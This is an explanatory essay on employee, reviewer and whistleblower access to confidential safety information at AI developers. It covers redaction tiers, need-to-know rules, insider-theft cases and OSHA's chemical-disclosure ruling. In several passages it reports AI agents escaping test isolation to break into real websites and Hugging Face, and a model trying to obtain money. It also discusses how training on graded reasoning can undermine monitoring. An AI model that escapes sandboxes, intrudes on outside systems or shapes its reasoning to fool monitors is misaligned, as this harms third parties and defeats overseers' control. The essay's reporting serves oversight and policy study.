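# Employee and whistleblower access to confidential safety information at AI developers

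## What AI developers keep confidential about safety, and who sees it

AI developers train large AI models and offer them to the public or to other businesses. Two of the largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Developers study how their models might cause harm, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or by breaking into computer systems on their own. The resulting safety information consists of test results, incident logs, risk assessments and known weaknesses of safeguards. Developers publish some of this information and keep the rest confidential. Within the limits of the law, each company decides which employees and outsiders may read the confidential material.

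Outsiders cannot learn what developers keep confidential by testing the models themselves, because companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argued that some of the most advanced systems might only ever be used internally, and noted that the public knew little about such use. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed one such system, an internal model called "Model 2" that it does not plan to release (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Nearly everything the public knows about Model 2 comes from what Anthropic chose to disclose.

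### The kinds of safety information

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) highlighted two capability test results for Model 2. On a general capability index, it scored only about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, another of Anthropic's strongest models. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A reader who saw only the index would think Model 2 was a small improvement. Axios reported that Anthropic also warned that its most concrete tests no longer register improvements, so even a reader with all the scores would need an insider to explain their limits.

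Alignment assessments test whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended and whether it might hide that it doesn't. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to be severely misaligned across the board without the company knowing. One limitation it listed was that models might notice tests more often than it believed. Anyone checking the argument would need to know how the tests looked to the model.

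Logs record what AI agents did. Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Anthropic searched the logs of 141,006 test runs in the summer of 2026 and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real websites. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August because they were gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged (Anthropic, 2026). The wider scan picked up the same four incidents.

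*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a clear example of a safeguard weakness. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that similar gaps it did not know about were now more likely to exist.

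Developers guard model architecture (how a model is built and how large it is) and training methods most closely as business assets. Anthropic forbids its outside reviewers to disclose a model's architecture, cost or size. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's description of the training data for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, licensed and contractor data, and other sources. Yet a training method can be safety information too. According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had repeatedly exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training. A model trained that way may learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader, and staff who read the reasoning for warning signs would then learn less from it. Details of training can therefore be useful to people judging whether the monitoring works, as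 well as to rivals.

### The grounds for secrecy

Developers give four main reasons for secrecy: commercial value, danger if misused, customers' privacy and legal privilege. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, lists similar reasons for redacting documents before they go to a wider group.

Developers keep trade secrets confidential because of their commercial value. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A rival who learned a training method, for example, could copy it without paying for the research. Legal protection depends on those reasonable steps, so a developer that let the information circulate freely could lose that protection. Many people can still share a trade secret if each has signed a confidentiality agreement, a contract not to pass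 it on.

Another reason for confidentiality is the risk of misuse, which would harm the public. A precise account of how someone got past a weapons filter also shows others how to do it. This reason for secrecy often weakens with time. While Anthropic's filters were off on its contractor platforms, an announcement would have alerted attackers that they could avoid the filters by getting work there. Anthropic published an account of the episode after fixing the problem, partly to prompt other developers to look for the same fault.

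Privacy concerns apply mostly to logs, which can contain anything customers typed, including medical questions and company documents. A developer can sometimes address these concerns by removing names or by showing the agent's actions without the customer's text. It may also have signed contracts promising business customers confidentiality, and Anthropic includes such promises among its legal reasons for redacting.

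Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers from courts and opponents. Lawyers often direct the inquiry after a serious incident, so the frankest account of what went wrong may be privileged, and a company that shows it to outsiders risks losing that protection. Anthropic promises outside reviewers a nearly complete text but may withhold material if sharing it would endanger the company's legal right to keep it confidential. It says it would rarely do this.

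A company may also withhold safety information because it is unfinished. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers its protections against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, explains that the internal version also contained preliminary analyses the company was still refining. The concern is that readers might mistake unfinished work for a finding, which would need to be supported by evidence about how readers interpret such work.

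### Seeing, keeping and passing on

Debates about access tend to conflate permission to see information, to keep a copy of it, and to pass it on. A person can have one without the others. An engineer may be allowed to read an incident log on a company machine but not to save it at home. A reviewer may be allowed to keep a full report for a month and to publish a judgment of it, but not its contents.

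The reasons for secrecy do not apply equally to reading, copying and disclosing confidential information. If a developer fears that the details of a weapons test will reach the internet, it has a good reason to control copying and disclosure, but it needs a further argument to stop an employee from reading the result on a secure machine. The three permissions are not fully independent, since each additional reader could leak the result from memory.

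Keeping a copy matters most in a dispute. An employee who read a worrying log but kept no copy can still report it to a regulator, who must then get the log from the company whose conduct is in question. For the employer, a copy on a private laptop is the kind of uncontrolled risk its security rules are meant to prevent.

### The people concerned

Safety staff, such as the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, run the tests and write the assessments, so they see the most. Other employees range from engineers who build the models to people in sales, law and building maintenance. Many of them work near the risks but have no role in assessing them.

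Contractors on Anthropic's rating platforms could use a model without its biological filters, but nothing suggests that anyone had told them so. In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic overlooked the platforms as a source of risk. A contractor who noticed the model answering questions it should have refused would have had safety information that Anthropic lacked when it wrote the report.

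Employee representatives are unions, works councils, elected safety representatives or others whom employees have chosen to act for them. They may have no technical role, and their claim to information comes from representing employees. Whistleblowers are insiders who report a suspected danger or breach of law to a manager, an authority or the public. Any of the people above can become one, and what they can report depends on what they could already see.

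METR is an outside assessor, an organisation that examines a developer's models or practices without belonging to it. METR has also worked inside the companies. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version of its February report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

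### One document and its versions

Different groups can receive different versions of the same document, as with Anthropic's August 2026 report. The public version is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy, then in force, specifies which text each group receives.

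| Version | Readers | What Anthropic removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unredacted | At least 200 employees | Nothing |
| Staff version | All employees with regular clearance | A minimum, by its own commitment |
| Reviewers' version, if a review takes place | One or more outside organisations | Only what the law forbids it to share, or what would cost it a legal right |
| Public version | Anyone | Material covered by its reasons for redaction |

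Sections 1.3.4 (scope and transparency of redactions) and 1.3.5 (governance and review) of the report's introduction cover changes to these rules since February. Under the July policy, Anthropic must disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version, and it may divide an outside review among several reviewers according to their expertise. It also commits to trying to give a brief reason for each redaction, though often only in very general terms. The published contents page of the February report lists one appendix as "[Appendix redacted]", with no indication of its subject.

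The policy also lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints part of Anthropic's board, require an outside review. The Trust had not used this power for the August report. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model able to automate or greatly speed up AI research and the redactions are too extensive for a reader of the public version to judge the conclusions. The Trust, the board, the chief executive or the officer responsible for the policy can decide that the redactions are that extensive. Anthropic points out that the many employees who read the full text can object if they think the public version misleads. Their access therefore serves as a check on the company's redactions.

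Anthropic does not explain in the policy how it chooses the 200 or more employees or what "regular clearance" means, and the strength of the check depends on such details. If managers pick the readers, the check is weaker than you would expect from the number. The governance rules do not cover whether readers may keep copies, and they make no provision for contractors or employee representatives. An earlier Anthropic risk report from 2026 described the readers of its redacted text as a dedicated Stress-Testing Team "alongside technical employees of Anthropic more broadly". The July policy sets a minimum number and drops the word "technical".

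Anthropic has made several commitments about how staff can raise safety concerns, but none of them gives employees a right to see more confidential information. The company says it will accept anonymous reports that it has broken its safety policy, offer at least one recipient who does not answer to the officer in charge of that policy, and protect people who report from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses (contract terms against criticising the company) to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Its page of voluntary commitments lists an emergency alert system and a general forum for concerns.

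Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft left out or hid too much. The resulting review criticized Anthropic for removing all of an incident that it considered among the most informative about the alignment of the company's models, and said a more abstract account could have been published. According to The Next Web, Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, but kept the redaction. The review is modest evidence of over-redaction, since the developer's own model produced it in 24 minutes. Judging the criticism requires the full text, which some employees can see but the public cannot.

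### The Hugging Face intrusion and OpenAI's rules

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got online anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". It said that capable agents could now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed, and it promised more isolated test environments and closer control of agents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September. He later sued, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

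OpenAI's published rules mostly concern how it approves and controls models. OpenAI (2026) presents its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cyber test, and in August the company responded by tightening permissions across its research systems, pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning training run, and beginning to rewrite its safety rules. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and from there to release. It also introduced safety cases,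 which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let employees request a summary of the test results and of the internal safety group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. This is narrower than Anthropic's rule because employees have to ask and receive only a summary. OpenAI appears to have published no minimum number of readers for the full documents. This does not show that fewer people read them, since a company can share documents widely without a written rule. But without a rule, an employee who is refused access has nothing to hold the company to.

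Both companies have also left officials' questions unanswered. In a follow-up letter, the office of US congressman Greg Casar (2026) said that Anthropic had not fully addressed which models and dates its 141,006 test runs covered, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and how one model had tried to obtain money. Bonta's office said that it could not tell how extensive OpenAI's problems were because the company had not answered its detailed questions, and it asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

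## The case for access only where the job requires it

Under need-to-know access, employees see confidential information only when their own work requires it, and they lose access when that work is over. Anthropic's rule for its risk reports instead sets a minimum number of readers. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, recommends need-to-know access to AI companies as a protection against theft of code and model designs. If a developer applied the same rule to safety information, an engineer could not read an incident log or the results of a weapons test unless her job required it.

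### Why each extra reader counts

A file that ten people can open can leak in more ways than a file that two people can open. One of the ten might sell it or take it to a new employer. Honest people also make mistakes, and METR, the outside assessor, warns its own staff about some easy ones. Someone might give a calendar entry a revealing name, which then appears on the display outside a meeting room, or bet on a public prediction market about something they know from work. Even a truthful "we don't have access to that model" reveals something, because the next refusal to answer will sound like a yes. An intruder who takes over an employee's account can also read whatever that employee can read, so giving access to careful and loyal people still adds risk.

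When a leak would help an attacker get past a safeguard, the argument for restricting access doesn't depend on the company's commercial interests, so people who distrust those interests still have to answer it.

Confidentiality agreements protect files much better than they protect what employees remember. An employer can demand that a departing engineer return a laptop, and can sue if he keeps copies, but it can't make him forget what he learned. California voids agreements not to work for a competitor, and its courts protect people who take their expertise elsewhere. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets lawyer, cites a 2020 California appeal ruling, *Hooked Media Group v. Apple*, in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. The court refused to let companies sue former employees merely for using their own knowledge in a new job, since that would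 amount to a ban on competing. In practice, it is hard to tell a person's own knowledge from a secret they have memorised. A company therefore has little control over information once it has shown it to someone, which is probably the best argument for need-to-know access.

A weaker argument is the legal one, that a company can lose protection for a trade secret it shares too widely. Lawyers for Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, made this argument to a jury in January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), they argued that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents in the case, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that nobody seemed to understand the company's labelling system.

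Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict*, a note for employers from the law firm Fisher Phillips, draws the lesson that the court accepted Google's precautions as reasonable, including a contract in which every employee agreed to hold confidential information in strict confidence. Wide access to many of the documents evidently did not prevent a conviction.

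Broad access within Google may still have weakened the case against Ding. According to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026), his lawyers argued that the jury had not found 97 of the 112 alleged secrets proven beyond reasonable doubt. That would leave 15, which might have been better guarded. Supporters of need-to-know access can say that letting many employees read a secret gives a defendant an argument in court. But the Ding verdict is not an example of a company losing protection for a secret because too many of its own employees, all bound by contract, could read it.

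### How companies restrict access

The basic method is called least privilege. A new employee can open almost nothing. When she joins a project, someone adds her to a closed group that has permission to open the project's folders, chat channels and code. When she leaves the project, someone removes her from the group. Because people forget this last step, companies also review from time to time who can open what.

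Codenames limit what people outside the closed group can learn about a project from calendars and hallway conversations. An employee who comes across "playful-panda", METR's example of a codename for an unreleased model, learns that a project exists but not whose model it concerns. This works only while the meaning of the name stays secret. Apple alleged in a July 2026 lawsuit that OpenAI's hardware chief, a former Apple employee, asked job candidates about unreleased Apple products by their internal codenames.

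Access logs record who opened or moved a file. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Ding describes an elaborate version at Google. The company logged employees' transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and its systems raised an alert if someone badged into a building in one place while logging in from another. Ding evaded the first control by copying text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. He evaded the second by having a colleague scan his badge in the United States while he was in China. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 files. Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, but found the earlier ones only when it searched his network history after learning that he had pitched his own company to investors in Beijing. The logs helped to convict him but did not prevent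 the uploads.

Ding told Google's investigator that he had made the December upload because he wanted evidence of his work. An employee who copies a log because she fears a cover-up would give much the same answer. Employers who forbid private copies can cite cases like this one, in which an innocent explanation was false and nobody could tell at the time.

The last control, ending access when the job ends, can fail in ordinary ways. The Information reported that many former Apple employees at OpenAI still had confidential Apple material because Apple's policy cut off most corporate systems when they resigned but left them access to files that colleagues had shared with them. Apple's lawsuit also describes an internal document for managers, marked "Need to Know", on security checks for departing employees. Apple alleges that its former staff at OpenAI passed the document to recruits who had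 not yet resigned.

Counihan and colleagues advise companies to watch high-value employees more closely if they are selling shares, interviewing elsewhere or hinting that they may resign. This is a sensible precaution against theft. But an employee who is about to resign over a safety dispute shows some of the same signs, and she may be the person who most needs to read the incident log in her last weeks at the company.

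### What insiders have taken

Most of the known and alleged thefts of 2025 and 2026 involve people who left for a competitor or started one. Apart from Ding's theft convictions, everything in this table is an allegation or an admission that the former employer reported.

| Person | Material | Did the job give access? | Kind of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Designs of AI chips and a network card, and software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer | Yes, according to prosecutors | Capability secrets |
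| Xuechen Li, xAI | Source code of the Grok model and training techniques | Yes, across the whole technology stack | Capability secrets |
| Another former xAI employee | Code for running models on large clusters of chips | Unclear | Capability secrets |
| A finance executive, xAI | Data-centre expansion plan | Unclear | Business plans |
| Two more former xAI employees | Work chats kept on personal devices | Probably, as these were their own chats | Unclear |
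| A former Apple engineer at OpenAI | Dozens of files from Apple's network | No, he had already left Apple | Product designs |
| A former OpenAI employee who returned to Apple | More than 100 files on an unreleased device | Unclear | Product designs |

Ding's case is the most thoroughly tested. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists what the jury found he had stolen, all of it concerning hardware and the software that runs it. In August 2026 the judge threw out the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, but the seven theft convictions stand (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero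 to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*), and Ding is appealing.

Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, the developer of Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleged that he copied the company's secrets from his work laptop on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling his shares, and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. It also said that he admitted the copying in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present. xAI had trained its staff in security, checked their backgrounds and encrypted their devices.

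xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost twice. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin found no allegation that OpenAI had induced anyone to steal or had used what they took, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). In June she dismissed the revised claim for good. Her rulings cleared OpenAI of these claims, not the individuals, and she thought xAI might have a case against a couple of them. OpenAI then asked for more than $1 million in legal fees, arguing that xAI should never have sued. Allegations in disputes like these are not findings, and the number of lawsuits is a poor count of the number of thefts.

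The evidence in Apple's case has so far impressed the judge more. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*, he said in October 2026 that he was highly likely to grant an injunction, and OpenAI promised not to use the disputed material while the case continues. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and made its own allegation about the returning employee the same day.

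None of these people is known to have taken a risk assessment, an incident log or a list of weaknesses in safeguards. The closest case is Li's alleged disclosure of Grok 4 training techniques in a recruiting presentation, since training techniques can bear on safety. So the known cases that reached a court do mostly concern capability secrets, as suspected.

Court cases are a skewed sample, though. Companies sue and prosecutors bring charges when the stolen information has commercial value, and knowing that a model failed a safety test rarely helps a rival much. Employers can also deal with a suspected leak internally, as OpenAI did in the inquiry connected with its dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026. The total number of filings is weak evidence too, because the record 1,552 federal trade secret cases that US companies filed in 2025 cover all industries. Beck Reed Riden also notes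 that California employers cannot stop staff from joining a competitor and have few legal tools besides trade secret suits.

Leaks to the press are even harder to count, because reporters protect their sources. The Information's report on Apple's file-sharing policy, for example, came from people "familiar with the matter". They disclosed a weakness in the company's own security, which is closer to safety information than anything in the court cases. The disclosure also helped the people Apple had accused, so the motive may not have been public-spirited. Even a few famous reports like this wouldn't be enough to estimate the rate of leaks.

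Ding and Li both had job-related access, so a need-to-know rule would have let them in. According to prosecutors, Google restricted the secrets in the original indictment to staff whose duties related to them. xAI described Li's access as "restricted and controlled" and said it was given only so that he could do his job. The two cases therefore don't show that the employees such a rule would exclude from safety findings are the danger.

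Supporters can reasonably reply that when a restriction works, there is no theft to report. One former xAI employee tried to open an internal document on data centres after he had started at OpenAI, and failed. If Li's permissions had covered only one part of Grok instead of the entire stack, he would have had less to copy, which is a good reason to divide up source code. The Google documents are a partial check on the reply, because many people could open them and the one person prosecutors charged was someone whose job gave him access. But others may have copied files without anyone noticing.

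### METR's own rules

METR does not sell models but still restricts information internally, which is some evidence that need-to-know access is not merely a commercial habit. In February 2026 it described a system with six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. Most of its staff can see its methods, test tasks and infrastructure, and it eventually publishes much of that work. It restricts information about unreleased models more tightly.

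When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename, and staff use it even when both people in a conversation know which company is involved. Only the researchers on that evaluation can prompt the model or read its answers. They work on a secret copy of METR's analysis code so that colleagues can't infer anything from the changes. New staff practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock questioning, and METR tells them to use only public information when they comment on a developer. METR logs slips and near-misses and reviews each one.

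These rules cover findings as well as designs. A METR researcher who isn't on the evaluation does not learn how capable the model proved to be, which counts against the view that only designs and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) should be restricted this way.

METR's rules may be weak evidence that developers need similar ones. METR gets its confidential information from developers and would soon lose access if it leaked, so its rules may reflect what developers want as much as its own view of the danger. METR says the rules mainly address leaks in conversation and through its computer systems, with theft by insiders as a secondary concern. Restricting access also has different effects at a developer. If METR keeps a researcher off the playful-panda project, her colleagues on it still have good reason to look for faults, because another organization made the model. At a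 developer, the small group with access may include the people whose work the finding would embarrass.

### Who decides what a job requires

The manager of a project is often the person best placed to decide what information each job requires. If the project has a dangerous flaw, that manager benefits when few people can read about it. Even a manager acting in good faith may restrict access, because someone who thinks a problem is minor will see no need for others to look at it.

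The rule also assumes that someone can tell in advance who will find a piece of information useful. Nothing suggests that access rules caused Anthropic to overlook its contractor platforms in February 2026, but the missing fact was the kind that one group can have while another needs it, and strict separation makes the two groups less likely to share what they know.

Supporters of need-to-know access can answer that checking is also a job. A developer can employ safety reviewers or auditors whose work requires them to see everything relevant, and it can put an office outside the project in charge of permissions, so that the project manager no longer chooses who sees the information. This meets much of the objection, but the employer still decides who the reviewers are, how many there are and what their job covers. Under the agreement that xAI requires of every employee, a person may use or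 disclose confidential information only if their work requires it or a company officer authorises it, and the employer controls both conditions.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and the main evidence of a risk. xAI told the court that trade secrets protect nearly everything it develops, including model weights, training data, tuning methods and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything). Its employee agreement goes further and covers any non-public information that a competitor could use to the company's disadvantage. A log of dangerous failures in xAI's product would fit that description.

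Training methods are the clearest example, because both rivals and the people who monitor a model's reasoning want the details. xAI sued to keep a competitor from getting the techniques that Li allegedly showed to OpenAI, which were for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the later stages of Grok 4's training. An xAI employee who wanted to judge whether Grok's reasoning was honest would want to see the same techniques.

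A developer can often separate safety findings from trade secrets. A safety team that reads "We accidentally graded the model's reasoning during training" learns what to worry about, while a rival learns almost nothing. Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure was of about that kind. Likewise, saying that a filter was off on a certain platform doesn't reveal how the filter works. For most findings, then, overlap with trade secrets is not a good enough reason to hide them from employees.

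Protecting secrets from competitors is a better reason to limit access when someone disputes a finding. An employee who doubts that grading had only a small effect on a model needs to know how often it happened, on which tasks, and how strongly it influenced the model. Competitors would want the same details. The conclusion alone is easiest to share, but it is not much use to someone who thinks it is wrong.

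### What leak data would have to show

The risk of widening access is roughly the number of added readers times each reader's chance of leaking in a given year times the harm from a leak. A leak of designs or weights would do so much harm that even a tiny chance per reader matters. For a safety finding, the chance of a leak and the harm from one are both unknown, and both could be small. The court cases don't help much in estimating the chance, since they document a handful of thefts but not how many people had access and didn't steal.

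A short record without leaks wouldn't be enough to show that wider access is safe. Suppose 200 people read an unredacted report for a year and none of them leaks it. By a statistical rule of thumb, if nothing happens among *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 200 readers that is 1.5% a year, which would mean up to 75 leaks a year if the company then opened the report to 5,000 people. A year without leaks among all 5,000 would lower the upper bound to 0.06%, or three leaks a year. Even these estimates assume that readers behave independently and that the company detects every leak, and the Ding case is a reason to doubt the second assumption.

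Anthropic could mark copies of the staff and unredacted versions of its risk reports, for example with slight differences in wording, and compare how often each version leaks per reader. The staff version would have to leak more often per reader to show that people without a job-related need are a greater risk. If the rates were similar, the extra risk would come only from having more readers, and the company could weigh it against the chance that one of the added readers spots a mistake.

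The harm from a leak is harder to measure. In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, Tishler points out that even a company with a strong case would struggle to prove that a rival had used its stolen secrets to build a model. Leaked weaknesses in safeguards may be easier to trace, because a developer can search its misuse logs for the leaked method and compare attempts before and after the leak. But the developer would also have to consider what outsiders could have found on their own. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities through the public service, with no insider involved. People who can query a model that many times can also look for gaps in its filters.

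A count of leaks would also need to separate harm to the public from harm to the company. If an employee tells a journalist that a developer ignored a failed test, the company suffers, but the public may be safer. Counting that with a leaked method for defeating a weapons filter would make wider access look dangerous only because of how leaks were counted. Developers could start with something like METR's log of slips and near-misses. They could then publish yearly totals by type of document, whether the person's job required access, and where the information ended up, without revealing the contents of any file.

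## The case for access by specialists only, and the US ruling that rejected it for chemicals

A company can also limit a secret to a few people by choosing them for what they understand, regardless of what their job requires. Supporters of this approach would give raw technical information to specialists, people whose training or job equips them to interpret it, and rely on them to protect everyone else. They argue that someone who cleans machine parts can do little with the exact name of the solvent, but an industrial hygienist, whose profession is measuring and controlling hazards at work, can look up how toxic it is, test the air and choose the right respirator. This would protect the cleaner while limiting the name to one or two people who are used to keeping confidences.

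A specialists-only rule is more generous than need-to-know access in one respect. Under need-to-know, the employer decides which jobs require the information, but a specialist may work for someone else, such as a union. However, a specialists-only rule shuts out people who obviously need the information but lack the training. At an AI developer, it might let anyone with experience of testing models read the incident logs, while engineers, salespeople and contractors would get only the specialists' conclusions.

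The argument holds only if non-specialists can't make good use of the raw information and can get a specialist's help when they need it. The US government relied on both claims in a 1983 rule about chemicals at work, and a federal appeals court examined the evidence for them in 1985.

### Who could learn the name of a chemical

In November 1983, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator in the US Department of Labor, issued its Hazard Communication Standard for manufacturing, where about 14 million employees worked with hazardous chemicals. Companies that made or imported chemicals had to assess the chemicals' hazards, label the containers, and write a data sheet for each product listing its hazardous ingredients and the precautions to take. Manufacturers that used the products had to train their workers and let them read the sheets.

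A company could leave an ingredient's name off the sheet by claiming it as a trade secret, though it still had to describe the hazards. The dispute was therefore over the chemical's specific identity, which unions told OSHA was the most important information. A worker can't identify a chemical from its warning, but anyone who has the name can look up the published research and check whether the warning is complete. An official of the electrical workers' union IUE gave the example of a manufacturer that doesn't disclose that a secret ingredient damages the liver, so the doctor at the customer's factory has no reason to order liver tests.

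Companies that sold mixtures replied that the list of ingredients was often their only real secret. Master Chemical Corporation put the cost of analysing a product from scratch at $50,000 to $1 million or more, with no guarantee of success. A rival that already knew the ingredients could work out the proportions for $500 to $10,000.

Nearly everyone agreed that a doctor treating a sick worker should get the chemical's name. The Chemical Manufacturers Association did not want to go much further, and it was especially wary of national unions because they also represent workers at competing companies. The tyre maker Michelin wanted to let workers appoint only physicians as their representatives, since physicians answer to a professional body if they break a confidence. OSHA (1983) rejected both positions in the explanation it published with the rule, because neither commenter had explained why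 hygienists or toxicologists needed the name less than physicians did, or why they would be worse at keeping it secret.

OSHA therefore let only physicians, industrial hygienists, toxicologists, and epidemiologists obtain secret chemical names outside emergencies, and they had to state their need in writing and sign a confidentiality agreement. In an emergency, a treating doctor or nurse could get the name immediately and complete the paperwork later. Workers and unions could not get names under this rule. A separate 1980 OSHA rule still let them ask for names their employer knew, but that did not help if the supplier had also kept the name from the employer.

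OSHA gave three reasons for leaving workers out. First, it had listed seven purposes that would count as a need to know a chemical's name, including testing the air, choosing protective equipment and studying the effects of exposure, and it thought these mostly required professional training. Second, it expected that health professionals who had the names would protect workers adequately. Third, it pointed out that each additional person who learns a secret makes it harder to keep and a leak harder to trace. OSHA added that it was not accusing workers of being more likely than professionals to break an agreement.

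Union practice gave OSHA some support for limiting access to health professionals. Michael Wright of the United Steelworkers testified that his union would show a secret name only to the few people on the case, typically an industrial hygienist, perhaps a doctor and perhaps one other person. OSHA also noted that nobody had argued specifically for access by people in their organisations who weren't health professionals. But it also said that unions and industrial customers gave secret names to their health professionals "and, as necessary, exposed employees", a wider group than the rule allowed.

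### The ruling in *Auchter*

The Steelworkers, the advocacy group Public Citizen and several states challenged the standard, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, heard their cases together. In *United Steelworkers of America v. Auchter* (1985), the court upheld most of the standard but struck down the restriction to health professionals, by two votes to one.

Congress had told the courts to ask whether "substantial evidence" in the record supported the factual claims behind an OSHA standard. The record consists of the comments, studies and testimony that the agency gathered while making the rule. Evidence is substantial if a reasonable person could accept it as enough for the conclusion, so judges may have to uphold a finding they doubt. If OSHA had produced a competent survey in which workers leaked secrets more often than hygienists did, the court would probably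 have had to accept that finding even if other surveys pointed the other way. In the Third Circuit, however, the burden was on the Secretary of Labor, who is responsible for OSHA's standards, to show that a standard was reasonable.

In the same case, Public Citizen wanted OSHA to treat every substance on a government register of toxic effects as hazardous. OSHA refused, saying that the register was too broad and could never be fully up to date. The court upheld the refusal because the register's editor had made similar points in its introduction. But it rejected OSHA's decision to cover only manufacturing. OSHA had good figures showing that manufacturing had 32% of all employment and more than half of reported illnesses from chemicals. The court accepted the figures, but evidence that factory workers needed the information most did not explain why a spray painter on a building site should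 go without the data sheets that a spray painter in a factory received.

The majority examined each of the Secretary's reasons for the restriction. On training, it cited the Steelworkers' examples from the record of workers who were not health professionals but had used chemical names to make their workplaces safer. According to the union, employees and local safety officers had often received some training, could use the basic reference works and knew how to find technical help. Even if the uses of chemical names "by and large" required a professional, as OSHA claimed, that would not by itself justify excluding everyone else. OSHA had also partly assumed its conclusion, since it drew up the list of needs largely from testimony about the work of health professionals.

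On protection, the majority found no substantial evidence that significant numbers of non-union workers could get a health professional's help before they needed treatment. Unionised workers were not much better off, because few local unions retained a health professional. This was the most damaging finding for the specialists-only position, because a hygienist's right to ask for a chemical's name can't help prevent an illness if the worker can't find a hygienist until she is already ill.

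The majority agreed that more readers meant a greater risk of leaks. But it said that the rule excluded people by type, and that nothing in the record suggested employees would break a confidentiality agreement more often than the same number of health professionals. This was the least convincing of its three answers. OSHA had never said that workers were less trustworthy, and excluding a whole type of person is one way to limit the number of readers. The following November, OSHA estimated that health professionals would make 6,000 to 12,000 requests a year and employees and their representatives another 11,000 to 21,000, so the ruling would nearly triple the number of requests. A better answer would have been that the rule already required a written statement of need, which would limit the number of readers without excluding anyone because of their profession.

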